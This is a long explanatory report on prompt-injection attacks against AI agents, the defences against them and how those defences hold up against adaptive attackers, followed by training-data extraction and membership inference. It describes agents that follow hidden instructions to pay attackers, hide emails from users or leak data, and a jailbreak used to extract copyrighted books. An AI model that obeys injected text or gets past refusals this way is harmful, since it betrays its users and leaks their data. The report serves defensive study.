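Some attacks on agents don't involve hidden text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports four attacks that separate research teams published within about ten days in July 2026, ranging from poisoning an agent's memory to hijacking Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. It didn't check whether a click was genuine, so any other extension in the same browser could fake one and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, Google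 Docs and calendar. This happened silently if the user had switched on a mode called "Act without asking". The harm resembles that of a prompt injection, but the flaw should be much easier to repair, because a program can check whether a click came from the user but has no comparable way to check who wrote a sentence in a prompt.

### How common are real attacks?

Everything described so far was the work of researchers. To find out what other people were attempting, Google searched the public web for prompt injections and published the results in April 2026. It used Common Crawl, which archives a snapshot of two to three billion web pages every month. A program first picked out pages with typical phrases, such as "if you are an AI". Google then used Gemini to check whether the suspicious text fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. These later steps were needed because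 most pages found by a simple search were papers, blog posts and articles *about* prompt injection.

Many of the real injections were harmless. Some were pranks, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone, and others were meant to add useful background to AI summaries. Businesses tried to make assistants recommend them over their competitors. Some site owners wanted to keep AI agents away, and one sent them to a page that never finishes loading.

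Google classed injections as malicious if they tried to steal or destroy data. It found only a few aimed at theft, and they were simple. Several sites contained commands to delete all the files on a user's computer, but Google thought these were unlikely to work. Most seemed to come from individuals who were experimenting or playing pranks. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

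Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so the rise may represent only a small number of pages. The search also missed private email, most social media and sites that require a login, because Common Crawl doesn't include them. Its first step would also have missed any attacker who avoided the typical phrases, as the Aim Labs researchers did in their email.

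Other companies found attempts with a clearer criminal purpose. In December 2025, Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. Its March 2026 account, *Fooling AI Agents*, mentions no confirmed case of this working on a reviewer in actual use. In the same week as Google's report, the security company Forcepoint described a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, written for agents that can spend money. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a coordinated campaign, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. But Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites, which suggests that some attackers share tools.

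By July, attackers were also trying to draw agents to their pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns, found by the security company Zscaler, that pushed fake sites up the search results. One site imitated the documentation of a programming library and contained instructions for coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. Zscaler tried the site on its own agent with 26 different models, and four of them paid. The other site posed as DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Two models accepted it as genuine, but only when they had no trusted reference for the real site.

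Criminals can now buy tools for such attacks. In July 2026, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* described tools sold on closed forums, from about $150 a month, that hide instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. An invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before the victim accepts it, and an assistant may read it there while summarising the day. The tools are still experimental, and Proofpoint doubted that an agent would process the text in one of the PDF files. It also thinks most criminals have little reason to switch to them yet, because deceiving people still works well.

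Hidden instructions can also come from a known, legitimate company. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in early December 2026, a developer in China found that ordinary requests to Alibaba Cloud were returning instructions for his AI agent to send his login name, his computer's internet address, the location of his code and the agent's own operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent them as a measure against suspected automated abuse, and said it would stop. The developer's agent sent nothing back, and there is no evidence that any other agent sent data. A rule that trusts replies from a company's own cloud provider would have let these instructions through.

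Public reports of confirmed victims are still few, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for most crimes, because victims may notice nothing. EchoLeak kept the hostile email out of the assistant's list of sources. In ShadowLeak, the request carrying the data came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and the monitoring at the victim's company might have recorded nothing unusual. To investigate a suspected theft, an insurer would need a record of what the assistant had read and which addresses it had opened afterwards.

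## How well do defences against hidden instructions hold up?

Microsoft's fixes after EchoLeak mostly closed the routes data had escaped through. Other defences try to stop a prompt injection earlier. A developer can train the model to ignore instructions in the material it reads, or add filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. The developer can also design the surrounding software so that outside text cannot influence certain actions, even if it fools the model.

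### Training the model to ignore strangers

To train a model against prompt injection, developers generate many tasks in which a document contains a stranger's instruction, and they reward the model for carrying on with the user's task. The insurer would get this protection with the model, for every tool and every kind of document, without having to set anything up. Most of the work falls on the developer, who has to repeat it for each new model. Too much of this training can also make a model ignore legitimate requests. The training makes a model more likely to resist hidden instructions but doesn't guarantee that it will.

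Two methods that need fewer resources change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks which parts of the prompt to trust. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, so that the model reads it last.

How well a defence holds up depends largely on which attacks the developer trains against. Adversarial training for images works as well as it does because the developer recalculates the attack against the current model at every step. Many defences for language models instead relied on a fixed set of attacks, which a model can learn to recognise without learning to resist others. OpenAI's GPT-Red, from 2026, is closer to the image method. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an attacker model, trained by trial and error, that plays against the defending model to make that model more robust.

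### Filtering what goes in and what comes out

An input filter is a detector that scans each email or web page before it reaches the model. The insurer could add one to any model and update it without retraining the model. But the filter misses injections that resemble ordinary text, and setting its threshold to catch more injections also makes it flag more harmless text.

An output filter checks what the model is about to say or do. Some Anthropic products offer an auto mode that combines such a filter with checks on what the model reads. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, detectors inspect whatever the agent's tools return, and a separate classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both.

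An output filter can also be a fixed rule. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that blocked any answer containing text from the model's standing instructions, which held three secrets. The test recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on the model to protect itself broke within 300 rounds of ten attacks each. But the researchers counted a leak only if the answer contained a secret or a run of words exactly as written, which is also what the filter looked for, so a secret spelled backwards would have passed the filter and gone uncounted. The attacks also came from users typing to the model, not from hidden text. A rule like this suits a password much better than insurance claim files, because a model can reveal a policyholder's injury in many different wordings.

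### Limiting what outside text can influence

CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, is designed to limit the harm if a hidden instruction fools a model. Suppose a claims handler asks the assistant to send a policyholder the document she requested in her latest email. One language model receives the handler's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, finds the name of the document, takes that document from her file and sends it to her. A second language model reads the email to find the name. It has no tools, so it can only return text.

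Ordinary software then runs the program and records where each value came from. Before every action, it checks a rule, for example that claim files may go only to an address in the policyholder's record. If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward all recent claim files, the second model may well follow it and return nonsense instead of a document's name. But the second model can't add a step to the program, because the first model wrote the whole program without access to the email.

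FIDES, from researchers at Microsoft, labels data to record whether the source is trustworthy and who may see the contents. Anything the system derives from an untrusted email is also labelled untrusted. The software blocks any action that would break a rule based on these labels, such as a rule against sending confidential data when a stranger's text has influenced the decision.

Neither design has to recognise an injection, so new wording doesn't help the attacker. But the protection depends on somebody writing the right rules for every tool. It also restricts only what the assistant does, so a builder who lies about the damage in an email can still cause a wrong summary. Some useful requests don't fit, because if the handler asks the assistant to do whatever the morning's email requires, no model can write the program before reading the email.

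### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

By 2025, many papers on defences against prompt injection had reported attack success rates near zero. Most of these figures came from tests that used a fixed list of known attacks, or general-purpose attack programs that nobody had adjusted to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who adapted their methods to the defence. The research team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

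In all their automated attacks, a program wrote a batch of hostile texts, tried them on the defended system, kept those that came closest to working and used the results to write the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrote the texts. In another, reinforcement learning also adjusted the attacking model's weights after each batch. The attackers had many attempts and a large computing budget, so the success rates below are much higher than a single email would achieve.

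| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching | Change the prompt | Above 95% for both |
| StruQ | Trains the model | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter the input | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Filters the input | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 95% |

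Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported that 2% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded. Attacks on MELON succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked, and 76% of the time without that knowledge. The researchers also got past Data Sentinel in every case. That defence checks whether an input stops a model from repeating a secret word. The last two of the 12 defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and the attacks on them succeeded at least 96% of the time.

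The filters failed partly because the successful texts read like ordinary office procedure and presented the harmful action as a routine step in the user's task. A detector strict enough to stop them would also have stopped many genuine messages. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer, since they block careless attackers and take few resources to run. None of the 12 defences limited the influence of outside text in the way CaMeL does, so the results are not evidence against that approach.

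The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. The automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a selection of scenarios, and at least one participant succeeded in each of them.

### Attacks that the user never notices

A larger contest followed, this time against the models themselves. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. The security company Gray Swan ran the contest with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. For a share of $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

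To win, a participant usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's answer. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A hostile marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees nothing wrong in the summary and misses the deadline. Most agents log their actions, but the logs are so long that few users would read them.

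Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates understate how often the agents did harm, because an attack normally counted as a failure if the agent mentioned what it had done. If an assistant emails out an insurer's claim files, telling the insurer afterwards does little to undo the harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer met the contest's conditions in roughly half of those.

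Despite the low success rate per attempt, participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main contest, and attacks on every model kept succeeding at a fairly steady pace. Capability was a poor guide to robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% on Kimi K2.

Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker therefore has reason to develop an attack against the strongest model available and then use it on companies with weaker ones. One template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with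 only small changes.

Unlike a stranger emailing the insurer, the participants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to trigger. But they had to succeed within a single turn of the conversation, and a real attacker might have longer.

### One attempt or fifteen

Success rates mean little without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

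1 − (1 − p)^k

The system card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, reports an attack success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The attacks came from a newer Gray Swan contest, whose organisers had selected 1,130 that worked on many models. With p at 0.2% and k at 15, the formula gives 3.0%, which is 1.5 times the measured rate.

Rounding explains some of the gap, since a true rate of 0.15% would also appear as 0.2% and would give 2.2% over 15 independent attempts. The rest is probably because the attempts aren't independent. For example, if 29 of 30 scenarios were completely safe and one failed 6% of the time, the average for one attempt would be 0.2%. Fifteen attempts would break the weak scenario with a probability of 1 − 0.94¹⁵, or about 60%, and would never break the others, so the average over all 30 would be 2.0%.

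Anthropic doesn't explain the gap, but another of its tests shows this kind of clustering. An automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 tasks in which Opus 5 operated a computer. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all on the same task. If the successes had been independent and equally likely on every task, they would have been spread across about nine of the 14.

The formula can be much further off. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an earlier Gray Swan test, a strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. The formula, which assumes independent attempts, predicts 38% within ten and 99% within 100. It is therefore a reasonable guide to the risk from a small number of attempts but overstates the risk from a large number, at least when the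 attacker doesn't learn from failures.

### Which model is the most robust?

In the July comparison, attacks had the lowest success rate within 15 attempts against Opus 5. The rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and ranged from 20.0% to 43.9% for the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public connections, which may have included some, so this difference probably didn't favour Claude. The ranking predates newer Anthropic models, including Mythos 5.1.

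Results also depend on the test. Anthropic ran a separate test with 129 browser tasks and ten attempts at each. The table shows the results for its models without outside safeguards.

| Model | Gray Swan attacks: success within 15 attempts | Browser attacks: success per attempt | Browser tasks broken within 10 attempts, of 129 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 3.70% | 11 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 29.7% | 71 |
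| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 31.5% | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.93% | 9 |

Sonnet 5 ranks last in one test and first in the other. Mythos 5 nearly matches Opus 5 on the Gray Swan attacks but falls far behind it in the browser test. An insurer choosing a model for its claims assistant would learn more from a test using emails and claim files than from any general ranking.

Filters made a larger difference in the browser than the choice of model. With auto mode on, the attacks broke none of the 129 tasks for three of the models and one for Opus 4.8, although zero successes in a test of this size don't prove that the true rate is zero. The effect was smaller in a coding test with 200 attempts per task, where detectors on the incoming text reduced the number of broken tasks for Opus 5 from 13 of 40 to four. Filters also vary a lot in quality. In earlier browser tests on Opus 4.5, Anthropic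 found that its old safeguards lowered the attacks' success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4%.

### Sixteen agents against one model

By autumn 2026, the attacks from Gray Swan's contest had almost stopped working on the newest models. Fewer than 1% succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to Google DeepMind's October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, cite that figure in their November study of whether the models had become robust or the attacks had become too weak.

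The researchers built 100 scenarios, each of which gave the model tools from two unrelated areas. In one, a user books a tutoring session, and the booking tool's reply contains an injected instruction to record blood pressure readings in a health tracker. The researchers deliberately chose harmless goals like this one. A model that has accepted an injected instruction as legitimate may still refuse to delete files because it recognises the danger. Refusing a harmless instruction is better evidence that the model noticed the instruction didn't come from the user. The researchers add that an attacker could cause harm by combining several steps that each look innocent.

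The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams of two. Each agent wrote injections, tried them on the target and received a score, with partial credit if the target called the right tool with some wrong details. Agents could post notes for their team, read summaries of other teams' notes and look up the best injections so far. Each team started with a strategy from a collection the researchers had developed against an older Gemini model. Each agent could query the target 20 times per scenario, for a total of 320 queries. The attack succeeded if any query produced the intended tool call with nearly every detail correct.

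The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt.

| Target model | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
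| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted every weaker attacker in at least 96.7% of scenarios within 150 queries. Its resistance dropped sharply only when the researchers used Argon itself as the attacker. Argon's agents settled on promising ideas faster and were better at making the unwanted tool call look necessary for the user's task. A developer who had tested Argon only against weaker models could have concluded that it was almost completely safe. The models in the bottom three rows, whose weights anyone can download, resisted almost no attacks. An insurer that runs such a model on its own machines for privacy should not rely on it to ignore hidden instructions.

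Extra queries also helped this attacker more than independent attempts would have. Argon lost 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and 34% within 320. At a constant success rate, the formula gives a loss of about 26% after 320 queries. The difference is modest for 100 scenarios, but it is in the direction one would expect from agents that learn from each failure. For Opus 5, extra attempts helped less than independent ones would have, because those attacks were fixed in advance.

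Several conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers had switched off the defences that normally surround Gemini. The agents could see how close each attempt came and what the target did, which someone emailing the insurer could not. An attack counted as successful if it worked once in 320 tries, even if the same text would usually fail. In a smaller experiment, the team left Google's outside defences on and used GLM-5.3 as the attacker. They took 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, an older benchmark with openly malicious goals. The agents broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of them within 25 queries. That is far below the rates in the table, but the attacking model was also smaller and had fewer queries.

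The study included no Claude or GPT models. Argon's 34% and Opus 5's 2.0% come from tests too different to show which of the two is more robust.

### Nearly solved or not solved?

Opus 5's results persuaded some people that prompt injection was nearly solved. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully" in a post quoted by Willison (2026). The Decoder went further with the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, although the article also cites OpenAI's admission the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

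Google's security team is more cautious. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that hidden instructions are not a problem that can be solved once and then left alone. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, thinks that prevention is "impossible in the general case" but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A reader replied that the paper cited for the impossibility claim is about jailbreaks and doesn't prove it. The reader added that a different kind of model might keep instructions and data apart, which may be true, but the insurer has to use the models that exist.

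Much of the disagreement is about which attacker to plan for. Against someone who reuses known attacks, the best models now hold up very well, and most of the hidden instructions that Google found on the public web were cruder than anything in these tests. Even so, an attacker with a 0.2% success rate who sends one email to each of 1,000 companies can expect two successes. Against an attacker with a strong model and hundreds of attempts, no model in the DeepMind study was safe. The study is the better guide to the next few years, because the models that attackers can rent or download will keep improving. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on model training alone.

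### What stronger protection costs

That makes the designs that limit outside text more attractive. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences, including several of these designs, against adaptive attacks, mostly on small models such as GPT-4o-mini. The attacker learned only whether each injection had worked and had just six rounds to improve it.

The input filters again did worse against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. On GPT-4o-mini, switching from fixed to adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter. With no defence, the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time. Even when there was no attack, PIGuard and Protect AI's filter cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text that the agents needed.

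CaMeL gave the best protection overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced the share of completed tasks more than any other defence. DRIFT, which restricts the agent to a plan based on the user's request, limited the adaptive attack's success rate to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini. On Claude Haiku 4.5, it lowered the share of completed tasks from 70.2% to 45.6%. Two other designs seem to balance protection and task completion better. Progent limits the tools an agent may call, and it let through 7.7% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini. ROPE checks whether sensitive details, such as a payee, come from the user. Each lowered the share of completed tasks by at most seven percentage points. Some of the AutoDojo researchers also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

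The wording of the user's request also affected how often attacks succeeded. Ma and colleagues compared requests that state the action and all its details with requests that leave the agent to find the action in the content it reads, such as "do everything on my to-do list". With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded against 17.3% of the fully specified tasks and 54.2% of the open-ended ones. When the user has told the agent to follow any instructions in a document, an injected instruction can look like part of the task.

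The insurer could therefore let its assistant summarise and draft freely, relying on a trained model and filters to catch most attacks, and put firm limits on the few actions that could cause harm. For example, a rule that payments go only to the bank account in the policyholder's record would hold even if the model followed every hidden instruction it read, provided the assistant could not change that record.

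## Can a model reveal the data it was trained on?

Rules about payments and files limit what the insurer's assistant can do, but they don't change what the model learned in training. Suppose the insurer fine-tunes its model (trains it further) on 50,000 old claim letters so that its drafts sound right. Someone who can only send the assistant questions might then get it to reproduce part of a letter, even if the insurer has restricted access to the letters themselves.

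### Why models memorise

Memorisation means storing particular training texts in a model's weights. Training raises the probability that a language model gives to each next token of the training text. General patterns are enough to predict most of an insurance claim letter, because thousands of letters use the same phrases. But no general pattern predicts a policy number, so the model can only raise that number's probability by storing something about it.

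A model usually retains very little of a document it sees only once in training. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the effect of a single exposure on OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developer publishes the training data and their order. They assembled 7,814 pairs of similar documents, randomly chose one from each pair, and repeated the last stage of training with only the chosen documents added. They then compared the resulting model with the original.

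Among documents that were new to the model and added once, training raised the logarithm of each token's probability by an average of 0.0221 more than for the partner document. That makes each token about 2% more likely. Over a passage of 50 tokens, the gains multiply:

e^(50 × 0.0221) ≈ 3

One added copy of a document raises the probability of a typical 50-token passage from, for example, one in a trillion to about three in a trillion. For scientific papers added up to 32 times, the increase in the logarithm of that probability was almost exactly proportional to the number of copies. Eight copies would therefore make such a passage about 7,000 times as likely, and 32 copies more than a quadrillion times. The effect also faded, and documents added early in the training stage kept at most about a fifth of their peak effect by its end.

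Larger models tend to memorise more of their training data, according to earlier research cited in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026). But design and training also matter. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports that changes in both have led Google's successive Gemma models to memorise less and less.

### From a prefix to a continuation

Extraction means getting a model to output memorised training data. In the standard test, a researcher splits 100 tokens of a training text into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token continuation, then gives the model the prefix and checks whether it produces the continuation. A match of 50 tokens, about 37 words, is normally long enough to rule out coincidence.

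In the simplest test, the model always picks the most probable next token, so each prefix has only one answer. Chatbots usually pick at random among the likely tokens instead, and the probability of a particular continuation is then the product of the probabilities of its 50 tokens. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) report that Llama 1 13B produced the exact continuation of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* with a probability of 0.143, or about once in seven tries. The simplest test would have missed this, because the model's most probable answer differed slightly from the book. The exact text and two near-copies had a combined probability of 0.358.

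Repeated sampling can bring out much less likely text. If a continuation has a probability of 0.001, the chance that it appears at least once in 1,000 samples is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 63%

and it reaches 95% after about 3,000 samples. The formula is the one used above for repeated attacks on AI agents, but here it is exact, because every sample is an independent draw from the same probabilities. A probability of 0.001 for the whole passage also requires less certainty than one might think. An average of 87% per token is enough, since 0.87⁵⁰ is about 0.001.

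### Whole books from commercial models

Companies train their chatbots to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and some also filter the answers. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested these safeguards on four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a simple jailbreak, sending randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. Once a model complied, they kept asking it to continue without giving it any more of the book.

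Their score is the share of the book that the model reproduced in the right order, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Altered requests before one worked | Share of the book reproduced | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
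| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The researchers chose different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models by how much they had memorised. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter. The researchers got more text out of it by starting afresh at each chapter and retrying after refusals.

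The researchers mostly picked books that another model had heavily memorised, according to an earlier study. Even so, most attempts reproduced 10% of the book or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of four books, including George Orwell's *1984*. No model got past the first step with *The Duchess War*, a much less famous novel from 2012.

All four companies have since replaced these models with newer ones, so the percentages describe the systems as they were in 2025 and may not hold for current products. The researchers told the companies about the procedure in September 2025, and three acknowledged the report. Three months later, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

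### Copying mistaken for extraction

A model can output a training text without having memorised it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) show this in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*. They asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, each supplied in full in the prompt, and it repeated 70.1% of them exactly. It also repeated 70.6% of 3,000 passages written after its training ended, because it was copying the prompt. Someone who had tested only the training passages could have wrongly reported an extraction rate of 70%.

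Short matches can mislead in a similar way, because a good model can guess how a common phrase ends. In another test, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used the standard 50-token prefix but asked for only ten more tokens. OLMo 2 32B completed 7.54% of the training passages exactly, but it also completed about 1.84% of comparable new passages, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions needed no memorisation. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% for training passages and at most 0.04% for new ones. They conclude that every extraction test should also be run on comparable text that the model can't have seen.

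Ahmed and colleagues ran such a check with a novel published on 31 July 2025, after training had ended for all four models, and none of the models could continue it. They supplied only a book's opening words and ignored passages shorter than 100 words, so neither copying from the prompt nor lucky guesses can explain their main result.

The objection is much more serious for Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, who reported that fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text, then gave the models summaries of other books. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) points out that their measure counted matches of only five words, pooled across 100 answers to each summary. The summaries were also detailed enough to reveal some of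 the books' wording. Liu and colleagues removed five-word phrases that appeared in both the summary and the answer, but a model could still rebuild a phrase from words scattered through the summary.

Their own breakdown supports much of this criticism. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 76.6% of the words counted as reproduced were in matches of five to nine words, and 5.6% were in matches of 50 or more. They also compared the books with unrelated books and answers, which estimates chance matches but not how much a book's own summary reveals. Some of the extraction is clearly real, however. Long matches covered 68.9% of the children's novel *Coraline* in GPT-4o's answers, and Cooper accepts that fine-tuning can bring out text memorised earlier. (Cooper also worked on the Ahmed study and on both of the other extraction papers described here, so much of this evidence comes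 from overlapping teams.)

A model may also have memorised text that nobody could realistically extract. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer book by the same author and estimated that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of the older novel. But only 12.3% of the novel would appear word for word, with 95% probability, within 100,000 attempts per passage. An attacker would need around 10²¹ attempts to extract some of the remaining passages.

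### Was this record in the training data?

In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a record tries to determine whether it was in a model's training data. The answer alone can be sensitive. If an insurer had fine-tuned a model only on suspected fraud cases, learning that a policyholder's letter was in the training data would reveal the insurer's suspicion.

Membership inference attacks rely on the small rise in the probability a model assigns to a text after training on it. A high probability alone proves little, because some texts are easy to predict. Stronger attacks therefore compare the model with reference models trained without the text. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to test the limits of this approach. They measured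 success by the probability that a randomly chosen training text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen new one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Under normal training conditions, this probability stayed below 0.7.

Banaei and colleagues reached 0.767 using the nearly identical original model as their reference. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the attack caught only 3.8% of the documents that the model had seen once. If 100 of 1,000 suspected documents were in the training data, the attack would correctly flag about four and wrongly flag nine. More elaborate scoring, with a separate threshold for each type of document, caught 31.4%, though the researchers added that analysis after planning the study. Attacks without a reference model did little better than guessing.

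Older studies often reported much better results because they compared training texts with texts published later, which differ in topic and style. Banaei and colleagues found that training a model on scientific papers also made it assign higher probability to papers they had never added. This rise was larger than the extra effect of adding a particular paper, so a similarity in topic or style can easily be mistaken for evidence that a text was in the training data.

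It is much easier to show that a developer used a whole collection than that it used a single document. With 13 matched pairs of documents, Banaei and colleagues' test would detect the collection 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A newspaper with thousands of articles could therefore have a good case, but a single policyholder would have almost none. The newspaper would still need the model's token probabilities, similar articles that the developer hadn't used, and a reference model close to the one being tested. Both studies used models with at most about a billion weights, far smaller than leading commercial ones.

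### Famous books and private records

The risk for a famous novel is a poor guide to the risk for one person's claim letter. The web and collections of pirated books contain many copies and quotations of the novel, so its words are repeated often in the training data. The attacker also knows the opening sentence and can check the output against a printed copy. A letter that appears once in trillions of tokens barely changes the model's probabilities. An attacker who doesn't know how the letter continues can't tell which of 1,000 samples, if any, is real, because a model can easily produce a false but believable injury for a named person.

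Fine-tuning increases the risk to private data. The insurer's 50,000 letters are a tiny collection, and developers often train on such a collection several times. Hayes and colleagues' attack scored 0.620 after one pass over a set of texts and 0.744 after two passes over half of it, which takes the same amount of training. A long dispute may also repeat one policyholder's name, address and diagnosis in dozens of letters. An ex-partner who knows the name and address could use them as a prefix and would recognise a correct answer.

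The 50-token standard is also less useful here because a diagnosis can take up only two or three tokens, though the standard does stop researchers from claiming memorisation too readily. An insurer that tests its own model should count a short leak as harmful and compare the results with those for invented policyholders to see how many correct answers are lucky guesses.

Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the texts that were easy to extract and those that membership inference could identify. A developer therefore needs to test for both, even with strong evidence that a model has memorised little.

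### Removing duplicates and filtering answers

Deduplication means removing repeated texts from the training data. Since each extra copy multiplies a passage's probability, reducing eight copies to one should prevent much of the memorisation, and it also saves computing time. Exact copies are easy to find, but the same letter may remain in the data with a new date or a different layout. Banaei and colleagues checked that their documents were new by searching for shared runs of 40 words, but even this method can miss shorter or reworded overlaps. Deduplication can't help with a secret that appears only once, and it has to be done before training.

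An output filter added to a finished model can block answers that match protected text. Gemini had a safeguard of this kind, which at first cut off the text in experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, but they got around it by changing their settings and requests. To protect private letters, the insurer would have to give the filter a searchable copy of every letter, which creates another store of sensitive data.

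Neither filtering nor training a model to refuse removes the text from the weights. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues compared the published versions of Llama 3.1 405B from before and after its training as an assistant. The earlier version reproduced much more book text, and fine-tuning the later one on novels brought most of it back. The exact amounts are uncertain because their measure is disputed. But anyone who can download a model can run it without the filter and fine-tune it to undo the refusals.

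### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the trained model. Imagine training twice with the same random procedure, once with a policyholder's letter and once without it. For every possible set of resulting models, the definition requires that

probability with the letter ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

and that the same holds with the two cases swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. If ε is 0, the letter makes practically no difference, and larger values allow it more influence. The number δ (delta) is a very small allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

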